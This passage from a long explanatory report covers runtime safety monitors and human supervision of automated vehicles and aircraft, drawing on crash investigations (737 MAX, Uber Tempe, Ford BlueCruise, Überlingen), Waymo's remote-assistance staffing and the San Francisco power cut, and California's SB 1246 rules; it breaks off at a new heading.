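Chattering, or switching back and forth, shows up as many handovers in a short time. If the follower's fallback returned control at just over 40 metres, the network might close in again immediately, and the drone would alternately brake and accelerate. The 50-metre return threshold prevents most of this. A blended system has no handovers to count, so engineers have to look for oscillation in the motion, as in the F-16 tests.

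The most serious failure is to have no safe state to fall back to. A drone that has entered a narrow street may not have room for the turn its proof relies on, and one with a flat battery cannot use any fallback that needs power. The warning sign is that fewer fallbacks remain workable, so the monitor should check that at least one exists before it permits the next action. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes such checks in self-driving software, but notes that they mostly concern immediate dangers. It adds checks on whether a command leaves enough of the vehicle's remaining budget to finish the mission.

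### Correcting an action or stopping the machine

A shield, such as the closest-safe-command filter, is a guard that changes unsafe commands and lets the machine carry on. Other guards stop the machine at the first sign of trouble. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) allow for either shielding or switching in their plan for systems that contain large AI models.

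| | Shield that corrects actions | Guard that stops the machine |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Continues, perhaps more slowly | Ends or pauses |
| What engineers must prove | That every corrected command is safe | That one stopping manoeuvre is safe from every state where it may start |
| What it needs to measure | Enough to calculate a safe command at every moment | Often less, once the stop has begun |
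| Main danger | Constant corrections hide a bad controller | The stopped machine is itself a hazard |

Stopping is easier to prove and suits a factory robot or a train between stations, but it suits a car on a motorway less well. Stopped driverless cars have also blocked emergency services. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so the F-16 tests used a turn.

A shield is the better choice where commands are occasionally slightly wrong and the measurements are sound. It works poorly when a sensor is broken, because its corrections depend on the same faulty measurements. Zheng and colleagues want perception software to report "unknown" or "degraded" in such cases instead of passing on a doubtful result as fact. A sensible design would correct small errors, record each correction, and stop or land the vehicle if corrections become frequent or the measurements unreliable.

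ASTM F3269-21 also allows a person to serve as the fallback, but the timing requirements still apply. If a remote pilot needs five seconds to take over the following drone, the monitor must act when the gap shrinks to 90 metres instead of 40, and the pilot must be ready at that moment.

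## Deciding what a driver, pilot or control-room operator can supervise

A safety argument that relies on a person assumes something about that person, such as the five seconds allowed for the remote pilot in the previous section. Engineers measure their brakes before they use a braking rate in a proof, but they have often guessed the equivalent figures for people. Decades of experiments and accident investigations provide a better basis for those figures. The findings are least encouraging for people whose only job is to watch a machine that rarely fails.

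### The work that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic account of this problem, Bainbridge (1983) argued that the more advanced an industrial plant's control system is, the more crucial its human operator may become. Designers automate the tasks they can specify, which are mostly routine, and leave the rest to the operator, including faults nobody foresaw. The operator therefore has to handle the rarest and hardest situations, but no longer does the routine work that used to provide practice for them.

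Bainbridge described how operators lose manual skill, especially timing. A rusty operator overshoots when moving a process to a new level, and then can't tell whether the swings come from the fault or from the correction. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people retrieve best what they use often. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Workers who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone summoned by an alarm has to act without that preparation.

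Asking the operator to keep watching does not solve this. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could watch a display for only about half an hour when little happened on it. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer is there because it decides faster and from more data than a person can, checking its decisions as it makes them is, in Bainbridge's words, "an impossible task".

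Suppose a car hands over to its driver once every 1,000 hours. Someone who drives 300 hours a year gets a handover about every three years. If engineers make the system ten times as reliable, the gap grows to 33 years, and the driver will be much worse at taking over. If drivers mishandle 1 per cent of handovers with the original system and 5 per cent with the improved one, the improved system is still safer, with one failure every 200,000 hours instead of one every 100,000. But an engineer who assumed that drivers would stay as good as before would have predicted one every million hours.

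### Complacency, automation bias and lost awareness

Researchers distinguish several ways supervision decays. Complacency means checking a machine less because it has been reliable. Automation bias means accepting the machine's suggestions, or taking the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well, despite evidence to the contrary. Loss of situation awareness means no longer knowing what is going on nearby or what is likely to happen next.

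Several failures of supervision can occur on a single motorway journey. A driver whose car has steered without error for a month may start reading messages. On looking up, the driver sees brake lights ahead but assumes that the car has detected them. When an alarm finally sounds, the driver does not know whether the next lane is free.

People who approve actions are prone to the same decline in attention as people who watch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, software that carries out many steps by itself, asking for permission along the way. After enough harmless requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve. The same could happen to a grid operator who has confirmed hundreds of correct recommendations. The paper argues from earlier research and reports no new experiment, so it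 gives a reason to measure the effect in control rooms but doesn't show that it occurs there.

### What the pooled experiments found

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested Bainbridge's argument in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* by combining 18 experiments that compared people working with more and less automation. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while it worked. When it failed, people with more automation performed worse and knew less about the situation. This harm was most likely when the automation chose the action as well as analysing information.

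Designers can use that boundary. When software sorts a control room's alarms by likely cause, the operator still has to think about the plant to decide what to do, but that is no longer necessary when the software selects the breaker to open. The experiments mostly used laboratory tasks, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size among professionals.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) ranks the aims of human oversight by how demanding they are. The least demanding is taking over when the machine reaches its limits, followed by detecting its errors. The most demanding is synergy, where the person and machine together do better than either alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, the combination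 did better than the person alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone.

In the experiments where people alone outperformed the AI, combining the two tended to improve on both, but where the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse, presumably because people overruled it at the wrong times. Few of the experiments resembled driving or flying, and AI has improved a great deal since. If the same pattern holds, that improvement should make a human check less likely to raise accuracy on decisions the AI already makes better. A person may still be useful for catching AI errors that people easily recognise.

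### The time a takeover needs

At 110 km/h a car travels 30.6 metres every second. The table shows how far it travels before the driver acts, and the total distance it takes to stop if the driver then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the rate used in earlier sections.

| Time before the driver acts | Distance by then | Distance to a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 31 m | 108 m |
| 2.5 s | 76 m | 154 m |
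| 5 s | 153 m | 231 m |
| 10 s | 306 m | 383 m |

If a stationary lorry comes into view 110 metres ahead, the driver has about one second to take over. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, most of them in simulators, of how long drivers take to resume control. The 520 average times in those studies ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds, with a mean of about 2.7. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when the alert used sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They responded more slowly when they were holding a phone or looking at another task.

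A designer should not use 2.7 seconds in a safety argument. It is an average of averages, so many people took longer, and Zhang and colleagues found that the spread grows with the mean. The measurement also ends when the driver first steers or brakes, which may be well before the driver has understood the situation. Participants in an experiment also expect something to happen, so they may react faster than drivers on the road.

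Ten seconds' warning is enough for most people to take over if the car can keep driving safely in the meantime. This works when the car is approaching a motorway exit or the end of a mapped road. But if the car fails to detect an obstacle, it gives no warning, and the driver must notice the danger unaided.

Boeing assumed too short a response time for pilots of its 737 MAX. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply. The safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and begin to counter it within about four seconds. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had found the outcome catastrophic.

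A pilot's reaction time mattered because MCAS kept turning the aircraft's horizontal stabiliser, at 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time. A pilot who reacted after four seconds had about 1.1 degrees to undo, and one who reacted after ten had the full 2.5. MCAS could then activate again. A faulty sensor also set off other warnings, including a shaking control column and messages that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) pointed out in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had triggered MCAS without those warnings. The test crews therefore had an easier problem than the crews of the two aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

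### Drivers who watch a car steer itself

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking, to avoid false alarms.

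The operator behind the wheel had been looking down towards a phone streaming a television programme until about a second before the impact. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak supervision of its operators and its lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors.

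An earlier alarm might have saved Herzberg. The car was travelling at 44 mph (19.7 m/s) and was about 110 metres away when it first detected her. A driver who took 2.5 seconds to respond would have had 61 metres left and needed about 32 to stop. But the software had not yet identified her as a person about to cross, and drivers would soon learn to ignore an alarm that sounded for every uncertain object.

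Ordinary drivers of Level 2 cars do the same monitoring that Uber's operator was paid to do, and some of these cars let them take their hands off the wheel. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise, in which three people died. In the San Antonio crash, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph hit a stationary Honda at night. The car ahead had swerved around the Honda moments before, as in the earlier example of the stationary lorry. Neither the driver nor the system braked.

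A camera on the steering column recorded where the driver looked in the last five seconds, during which the car covered 167 metres:

- at the screen in the dashboard for 1.4 seconds, then at the road for 0.4;
- at the screen for 1.6 seconds, then at the road for 0.4;
- at the screen for 1 second, then at the road for 0.2.

Each look at the screen was shorter than the two seconds that NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, recommends as a maximum for in-car devices. Ford's monitor warned the driver only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds reset its timer. The monitor therefore rated the driver attentive, with medium to high confidence, until the crash.

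In Philadelphia the driver seemed to be looking ahead for the last five seconds before the crash. An image from two seconds before it shows a rectangular object in her hand, probably a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators put another person in the same position in an identical car and found that the monitor consistently classified looking at the phone as looking at the road. The driver had also been drinking and was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone.

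Ford had made these drivers the main protection against a hazard they may not have known about. The Mach-E's cruise control was designed not to slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph, because at long range it might mistake a sign or a bridge for one. This was not in the owner's manual. Ford also told investigators that it would not expect the separate emergency braking to recognise a stationary vehicle at such speeds in the dark. A driver who had watched the car slow smoothly behind moving traffic for months had good reason to expect it to stop for a parked car too.

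Tesla drivers may have had a similar problem with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examines nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect that its cameras were impaired, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla found that a later update might have affected three of the nine. The agency has not yet decided whether the cars have a safety defect.

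In July the regulator followed up with a letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which raises the possibility that the drivers did not know they needed to intervene. It asks how long the software takes to recognise poor visibility, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert the system switches off. Those intervals and the driver's response time determine whether the driver can take over in time, and a maker should know the intervals before it sells the feature.

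Late warnings also feature in a separate investigation of FSD cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports that the agency had 62 complaints by December 2025 and that many drivers said they had received no warning. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in California and hit a parked police car. Its driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators have not confirmed that it was on (Digital Trends, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, 2026).

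### When a person overrules a correct machine

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo jet were converging at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. According to the German accident investigators' 2004 report, an air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb, while the cargo jet's system issued one to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended, and they collided 36 seconds after the systems issued their instructions, killing all 71 people aboard.

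The controller could not see the systems' advice. He was working two stations alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual collision warning. The Tupolev's crew had contradictory guidance, because their manual treated the controller's instructions as the more important safeguard and the onboard system as an addition. International rules have since made clear that pilots must follow the onboard system.

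Whether a person or an automated system should have priority depends on which has the better information. At Überlingen, the two collision-avoidance systems had exchanged data and coordinated their advice, but the controller did not know they had done so. In the 737 MAX crashes, MCAS relied on one faulty sensor, while the pilots had a second set of instruments and could see that the aircraft was not climbing too steeply. A designer should therefore decide priority separately for each function and each kind of failure, and record the decisions in one place.

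A person's override can also be harmful. In June 2026 a Tesla in Katy, Texas, crossed a junction on a residential street, left the road and killed someone inside a house. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) gives preliminary findings that the driver had FSD engaged but overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car was doing more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. The cause is still under investigation. Cars let drivers override the software with the accelerator so that they can escape danger when it makes a mistake, but most designs don't block the override when the driver is the one who is wrong.

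### Where people do help

The day before the first 737 MAX crash, another crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They switched off the electric motor that MCAS used to move the stabiliser, trimmed the aircraft by hand and landed at their destination. No procedure mentioned MCAS, and most pilots had never heard of it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that safety specialists tend to treat such variability in what people do as a liability, although few of their own solutions would work without it.

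People are most likely to be a real safeguard when the job meets these conditions:

- *Enough time.* The slowest person the designer intends to rely on can notice, understand and act before the danger arrives. A control-room operator with several minutes may manage, and a motorway driver with one second will not.
- *Independent information.* The person can see the danger without relying on the machine that has missed it. A driver can see a parked car through the windscreen, but a remote worker who sees only through the car's cameras is as blind in fog as the software.
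- *An active task.* The person regularly decides or does something that requires knowing the current situation.
- *Real authority.* The person's action takes effect and does not have to compete with the machine, as the MAX pilots' did.
- *Practice.* The person has recently done the difficult part, in service or in a simulator.

Meeting the other conditions rarely makes up for a missing one. The San Antonio driver could see the road and had full authority over the brakes, but had no active task. The Überlingen controller was busy and experienced but lacked information. Each condition should be checked for each kind of failure, since a pilot may have minutes to deal with a fuel leak but seconds for a runaway stabiliser.

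The time available to respond is the easiest condition to check, and it often decides whether a person can supervise. Bainbridge advised that an operator may shut a process down by hand if it can be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. A process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built.

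### Comparing the remedies

Most carmakers have tried to keep Level 2 drivers attentive by monitoring them. Older systems only detected slight turns of the steering wheel, which drivers can fake with a weight. Eye-tracking cameras are better, but their value depends on the thresholds. The table compares the Ford system in the two crashes with what Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, requires for its top ratings.

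| | Ford system in the crashes | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away before a warning | 5 s | 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Warning after 10 s in any 30 s |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 s | 2 s |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

The NTSB estimated that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so he would have triggered the cumulative limit, though perhaps only a few seconds before the crash. Whether a warning would have worked is less certain, because the Ford had already warned him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact, and he was looking at the screen again within three seconds of the second warning. A monitor that can only issue warnings may also need to intervene when they are repeated, for example by slowing the car or locking the screen. A camera also cannot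 detect when someone is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

Good evidence supports using alarms for problems the machine can detect. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, drivers responded sooner to sound and vibration than to a visual signal alone. Alarms don't help when the machine fails to detect the problem, as in the Tesla crashes, and large numbers of alarms make matters worse, as in the 737 MAX. Bainbridge adds that automatic control can hide a slow failure by compensating for it until it no longer can. An autopilot that needs steadily more rudder to fly straight should alert the crew to the trend while they still have time to investigate.

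The experiments most directly support having the person keep doing some of the work, because the harm that Onnasch and colleagues found grew when automation began to choose actions. A pilot might fly some approaches by hand, and Bainbridge suggested that a plant operator take manual control for a short period in each shift. If that is too risky or expensive, they can practise in a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to include general strategies for diagnosing problems as well as drills. Inventing work to keep operators alert is less promising. Bainbridge warned against adding artificial failures, because operators would then stop trusting the system.

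Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people using AI agents pause deliberately at important decisions, rotate out before they tire, and do exercises that preserve their skills. These measures are consistent with the older findings but still need their own trials.

The last remedy is to remove the duty to watch, either by having the machine handle its own failures, as at Level 4, or by having the person drive while the machine watches. The second arrangement has the best record. The NTSB cites several studies in which forward-collision warnings and automatic emergency braking reduced crashes or their severity. It also cites a 2024 study by an American insurers' institute, which found that Nissans and BMWs with Level 2 systems did not have fewer crashes than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. The cars were from model years 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better. But other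 research the board reviewed found that drivers look away for longer and handle their phones and screens more when a Level 2 system is on.

Machines are better suited than people to watching for an emergency and braking, because they never get bored and can act in a fraction of a second. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stationary vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking 146 feet away. According to one study of crash data, that reduction in speed cuts the risk of serious or fatal injury from roughly 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The F-16's ground-collision system similarly leaves routine control to the person and the emergency response to the machine.

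A maker choosing among these remedies should therefore first automate the response to anything that happens too fast for a person to handle. It should then give the person an active share of the work and practice at doing it. Monitoring and alarms should support that role, since monitoring is weakest when it is the only thing keeping a bored driver ready.

### Who takes the blame

The operator in Tempe pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and was sentenced to three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

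In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) makes a related objection to laws that require human oversight. Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight they require. The requirement then does harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe enough to use and moves responsibility from those who chose the system to those who operate it. Gaube and colleagues also worry about people being held responsible for harm they lack the power to prevent.

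The BlueCruise findings give this objection some support. The NTSB writes that decades of research have conclusively shown people to be poorly suited to monitoring automation, yet it names the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes and lists the design of Ford's system as a contributing factor. But the design did not make the Philadelphia driver drink or speed, and a rule that excused her would remove a reason for others not to do the same. Operators are also not always the ones blamed. After Überlingen, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic company, three of them managers, over the conditions in which the controller had been working.

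Another reason to keep people involved is that machines still meet situations nobody specified, and people can sometimes handle them, as the crew who saved the 737 MAX did. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) defend meaningful human control, a principle that began in debates about autonomous weapons. It requires that people understand what a system does, can intervene effectively and can be traced as responsible for the result. If nobody has such control, they argue, responsibility becomes too vague to hold anyone to account. Bainbridge expected that the public would not accept some high-risk systems without a human role.

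These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Liu and Xu's conditions for useful supervision would rule out most of the nominal supervisors whom Elish and Green describe. The conditions also do not require the responsible person to act within seconds. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which people study how a system has behaved over days or weeks and change it. An engineer who reviews a month of hard-braking incidents and has the authority to suspend the service meets all the conditions, whereas a driver who must catch the next failure at 110 km/h may meet hardly any.

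Green would require an agency to produce evidence that people can perform the oversight before relying on them, and the same requirement would suit a carmaker or an airline. The test is simple to design. If 59 randomly chosen drivers, not told what to expect, all take over safely in a simulator, the maker can claim with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of such drivers would. In a fleet that needs 1,000 such takeovers a day, that still allows up to 50 failures, so the car would also need to be able to stop safely by itself.

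## Using remote staff to help driverless vehicles

A car that can stop safely by itself does not need a driver ready to take over, but it may need someone to help it get moving again. Companies that run driverless taxis and lorries employ people in distant control rooms to do this. Nearly all of these companies limit their staff to remote assistance, which means giving the vehicle advice. Remote driving is riskier because a late command can cause a crash, while late advice leaves the car waiting.

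### From a request to an answer

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how they use remote staff. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, replied for the lorry company Aurora, and the other six also sent letters. Their accounts differ in detail, but a typical request goes like this:

1. The vehicle's software meets something ambiguous, such as a lane blocked by an unloading van. It stops if it has to, then sends a question or a proposed plan, along with its camera views.
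2. The company's system passes the request to a free agent who is qualified to handle it.
3. The agent answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
4. The vehicle checks the advice against what its sensors detect at that moment, then follows, delays or rejects it. One Waymo car put off taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.
5. The agent takes the next request, which may come from any vehicle in the fleet.

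Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, says in its letter that its agents answer cars' requests in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the software settles most questions before the answer arrives. The agents do not watch cars between requests, but they do handle some emergencies. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a pupil in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

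### Why delay matters more in remote driving

A remote driver steers by pictures that are already out of date. If the network takes 150 milliseconds each way and the car is doing 50 km/h, the car moves 2.1 metres before the picture arrives and another 2.1 metres before the driver's command reaches it, on top of the distance covered while the driver reacts. The delay affects steering most, because the driver sees the effect of a correction only 0.3 seconds after making it and may have added a second correction by then, making the car weave.

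Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It found no equivalent limit for remote assistance. The companies disclosed these network delays, which exclude the agent's thinking time:

| Company | Typical delay, one way | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
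| Waymo, staff in the United States | 150 ms | Not given |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 ms | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not given | Not given |

For a stationary car with a question, all of these are trivial beside the seconds an agent spends looking at the scene.

Of the seven, only Tesla reported that its staff may drive a car directly. They may do this only as a last resort, starting from a standstill and staying at or below 10 mph. At 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres in 0.3 seconds. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February it had used the tool only in training.

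### How many people a fleet needs

In *Written Testimony* (2026), Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, described the company's safety process to a Senate committee on 4 February but did not mention remote staff. Under questioning that day, Peña confirmed that some of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines, according to SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026).

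Two weeks later, Waymo published staffing figures in *Advice, not control* (2026). It has about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. But its letter to Markey, sent the same day, described operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential. None of the other six letters includes a headcount.

For example, if each vehicle in a fleet of 1,000 needs one minute of help every two hours, the fleet needs 500 minutes of help an hour, enough to keep about 8 people busy. The table compares staffing levels in an ordinary hour and when a single event makes every vehicle call at once, for two minutes each. The figures for the ordinary hour use the standard call-centre formula.

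| People on duty | Ordinary hour: requests that have to wait | Ordinary hour: average wait | Everyone calls at once: time to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About half | 18 s | 200 min |
| 12 | 18% | 3 s | 167 min |
| 20 | Fewer than 1 in 2,000 | Almost none | 100 min |
| 200 | Almost none | Almost none | 10 min |

Twenty people seem more than enough on an ordinary day but are far too few in the surge. The formula assumes that vehicles call independently of one another, which is false when a shared cause makes many call at once, just as duplicate sensors fail together when they share a fault. Preventing calls is cheaper than hiring enough people for the surge, since nearly all of them would be idle the rest of the time. If the vehicles could handle nine in ten of these situations without help, 20 people would clear the remaining calls in ten minutes.

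### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes sent requests for a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the requests piled up and some cars waited at junctions for a reply.

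According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, the first lights failed around noon, and for hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm requests for remote help rose far above their usual level, and 55 minutes later the company suspended its service. A queue can behave this way when requests start arriving faster than staff can answer them. Twenty people who spend two minutes on each request can answer 600 an hour, so they can keep up with 550, but at 700 the backlog grows by 100 every hour.

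Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Several accounts wrongly reported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of them, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that at least three of the stopped cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The surge had also slowed the hotline, which the city needed to get cars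 moved.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right. Asking for confirmation made each crossing a little safer but also made hundreds of cars depend on the same few people. Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff who treat each car separately may free them in the wrong order.

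Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often. This follows the example's recommendation to reduce calls, but it relies more on the software's decisions at dark junctions and deals only with power cuts. KQED (2026) reports that on 4 July 2026 more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks and blocked it for hours.

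### A wrong answer about a school bus

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals. By December 2025, state officials had counted at least 19 violations by Waymo cars since the school year began, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo found a software fault that let cars slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on. It updated the software on 17 November but refused Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). On 10 December it notified NHTSA of a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

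The next known failure, on 12 January 2026, was a remote agent's mistake. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with flashing red lights and both stop arms out. Several other cars drove past. The Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The investigation is still open, and the board has not explained the agent's mistake. In March another Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Austin, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

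A poor camera view or a habit of approving requests without checking them properly would explain the agent's mistake better than the two causes Markey's office asks about, a slow connection and the lack of an American driving licence. A licensing problem seems unlikely because the agent was in the United States. A slow connection also seems unlikely because the bus had been showing its signals long enough for several cars to pass it, so a picture a fraction of a second old would still have shown the signals.

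All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. A vehicle can do this only when it detects the danger itself, as with the cyclist. If it requested help because its software couldn't determine whether it was safe to proceed, a wrong answer removes the only reason for it to remain stopped.

A better design would consider how much harm each mistake could do. A wrong "no" about a school bus could kill a child, while a wrong "yes" wastes a minute. A company could require two agents to agree before a car moves off. If each is wrong once in 100 times and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000 times. Their errors would not be independent if both were looking at the same blurred picture.

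### Emergency scenes and the July letter

Remote assistance usually begins with a request from the car, which won't send one if it has not detected a problem. In an open letter of 8 July, NHTSA (2026) told developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency services. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the claim that such scenes are rare "edge cases".

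Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) treats Waymo as the letter's target, though the letter names no company. Mondaq (2026) notes that the letter also sets no performance standard. In it, the agency summoned developers to meetings by the end of July and warned that it would use its enforcement powers against those who did not fix significant safety problems.

### What California now requires

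California had already gone further under a law passed in 2024. The state lets emergency officials contact the company, so they don't have to wait for the car to notice them. Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, adds to these rules, and most of the additions take effect on 1 July 2028. The table draws on The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) and Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*.

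| | 2026 rules | Added by SB 1246 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a person | A hotline that staff answer within 30 seconds, and a two-way voice link in every vehicle | Enough communications capacity for the highest number of simultaneous remote sessions |
| Emergency exclusion zones | The company directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of an official message | The company acknowledges each message within two minutes |
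| Remote staff | Licence, permit and training standards for remote drivers and assistants | Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California |
| Stranded vehicles | Emergency crews get access to a manual override | The company immediately sends a technician who can move or tow the vehicle |
| Fleet-wide failures | No specific duty | The company tells local governments where its vehicles are and what state they are in |
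| Blocking emergency crews for over 30 minutes | No specific penalty | Up to $10,000 per vehicle |

The San Francisco dispatcher's 53 minutes on hold is more than 100 times the new limit for answering calls. However, a company could answer within the limit and still leave the car where it is. Similarly, the two-minute rule, as the California DMV describes it, requires the company only to issue the direction to its fleet, so a car stuck in traffic could still be inside the zone long afterwards. The technicians required from 2028 should help move stuck cars.

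Earlier versions of SB 1246 had stricter staffing rules. *No Driver, No Oversight?*, from Senator Cortese's office, promised to end the practice of one person monitoring dozens of vehicles, and the bill at first required one remote worker for every three vehicles. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that a fixed ratio doesn't account for how often vehicles need help. According to a California Legislature analysis, legislators eased the requirement to one worker for every five vehicles. The Legal 500 lists no ratio in the signed law.

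In the example fleet, a ratio of one remote worker to five vehicles would require 200 people. They would clear the surge in ten minutes, but on an ordinary day about 192 of them would have nothing to do. Reason Foundation's objection to the ratio is therefore reasonable, but dropping it would leave staffing unaddressed, and spare communications capacity is no use if nobody is free to answer. Requiring companies to meet a limit on waiting times in a simulated power cut would address the problem more directly.

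A bill in Congress would apply the 30-second and two-minute limits nationally, but The Legal 500 considers it unlikely to advance before the current Congress ends.

### Staff abroad

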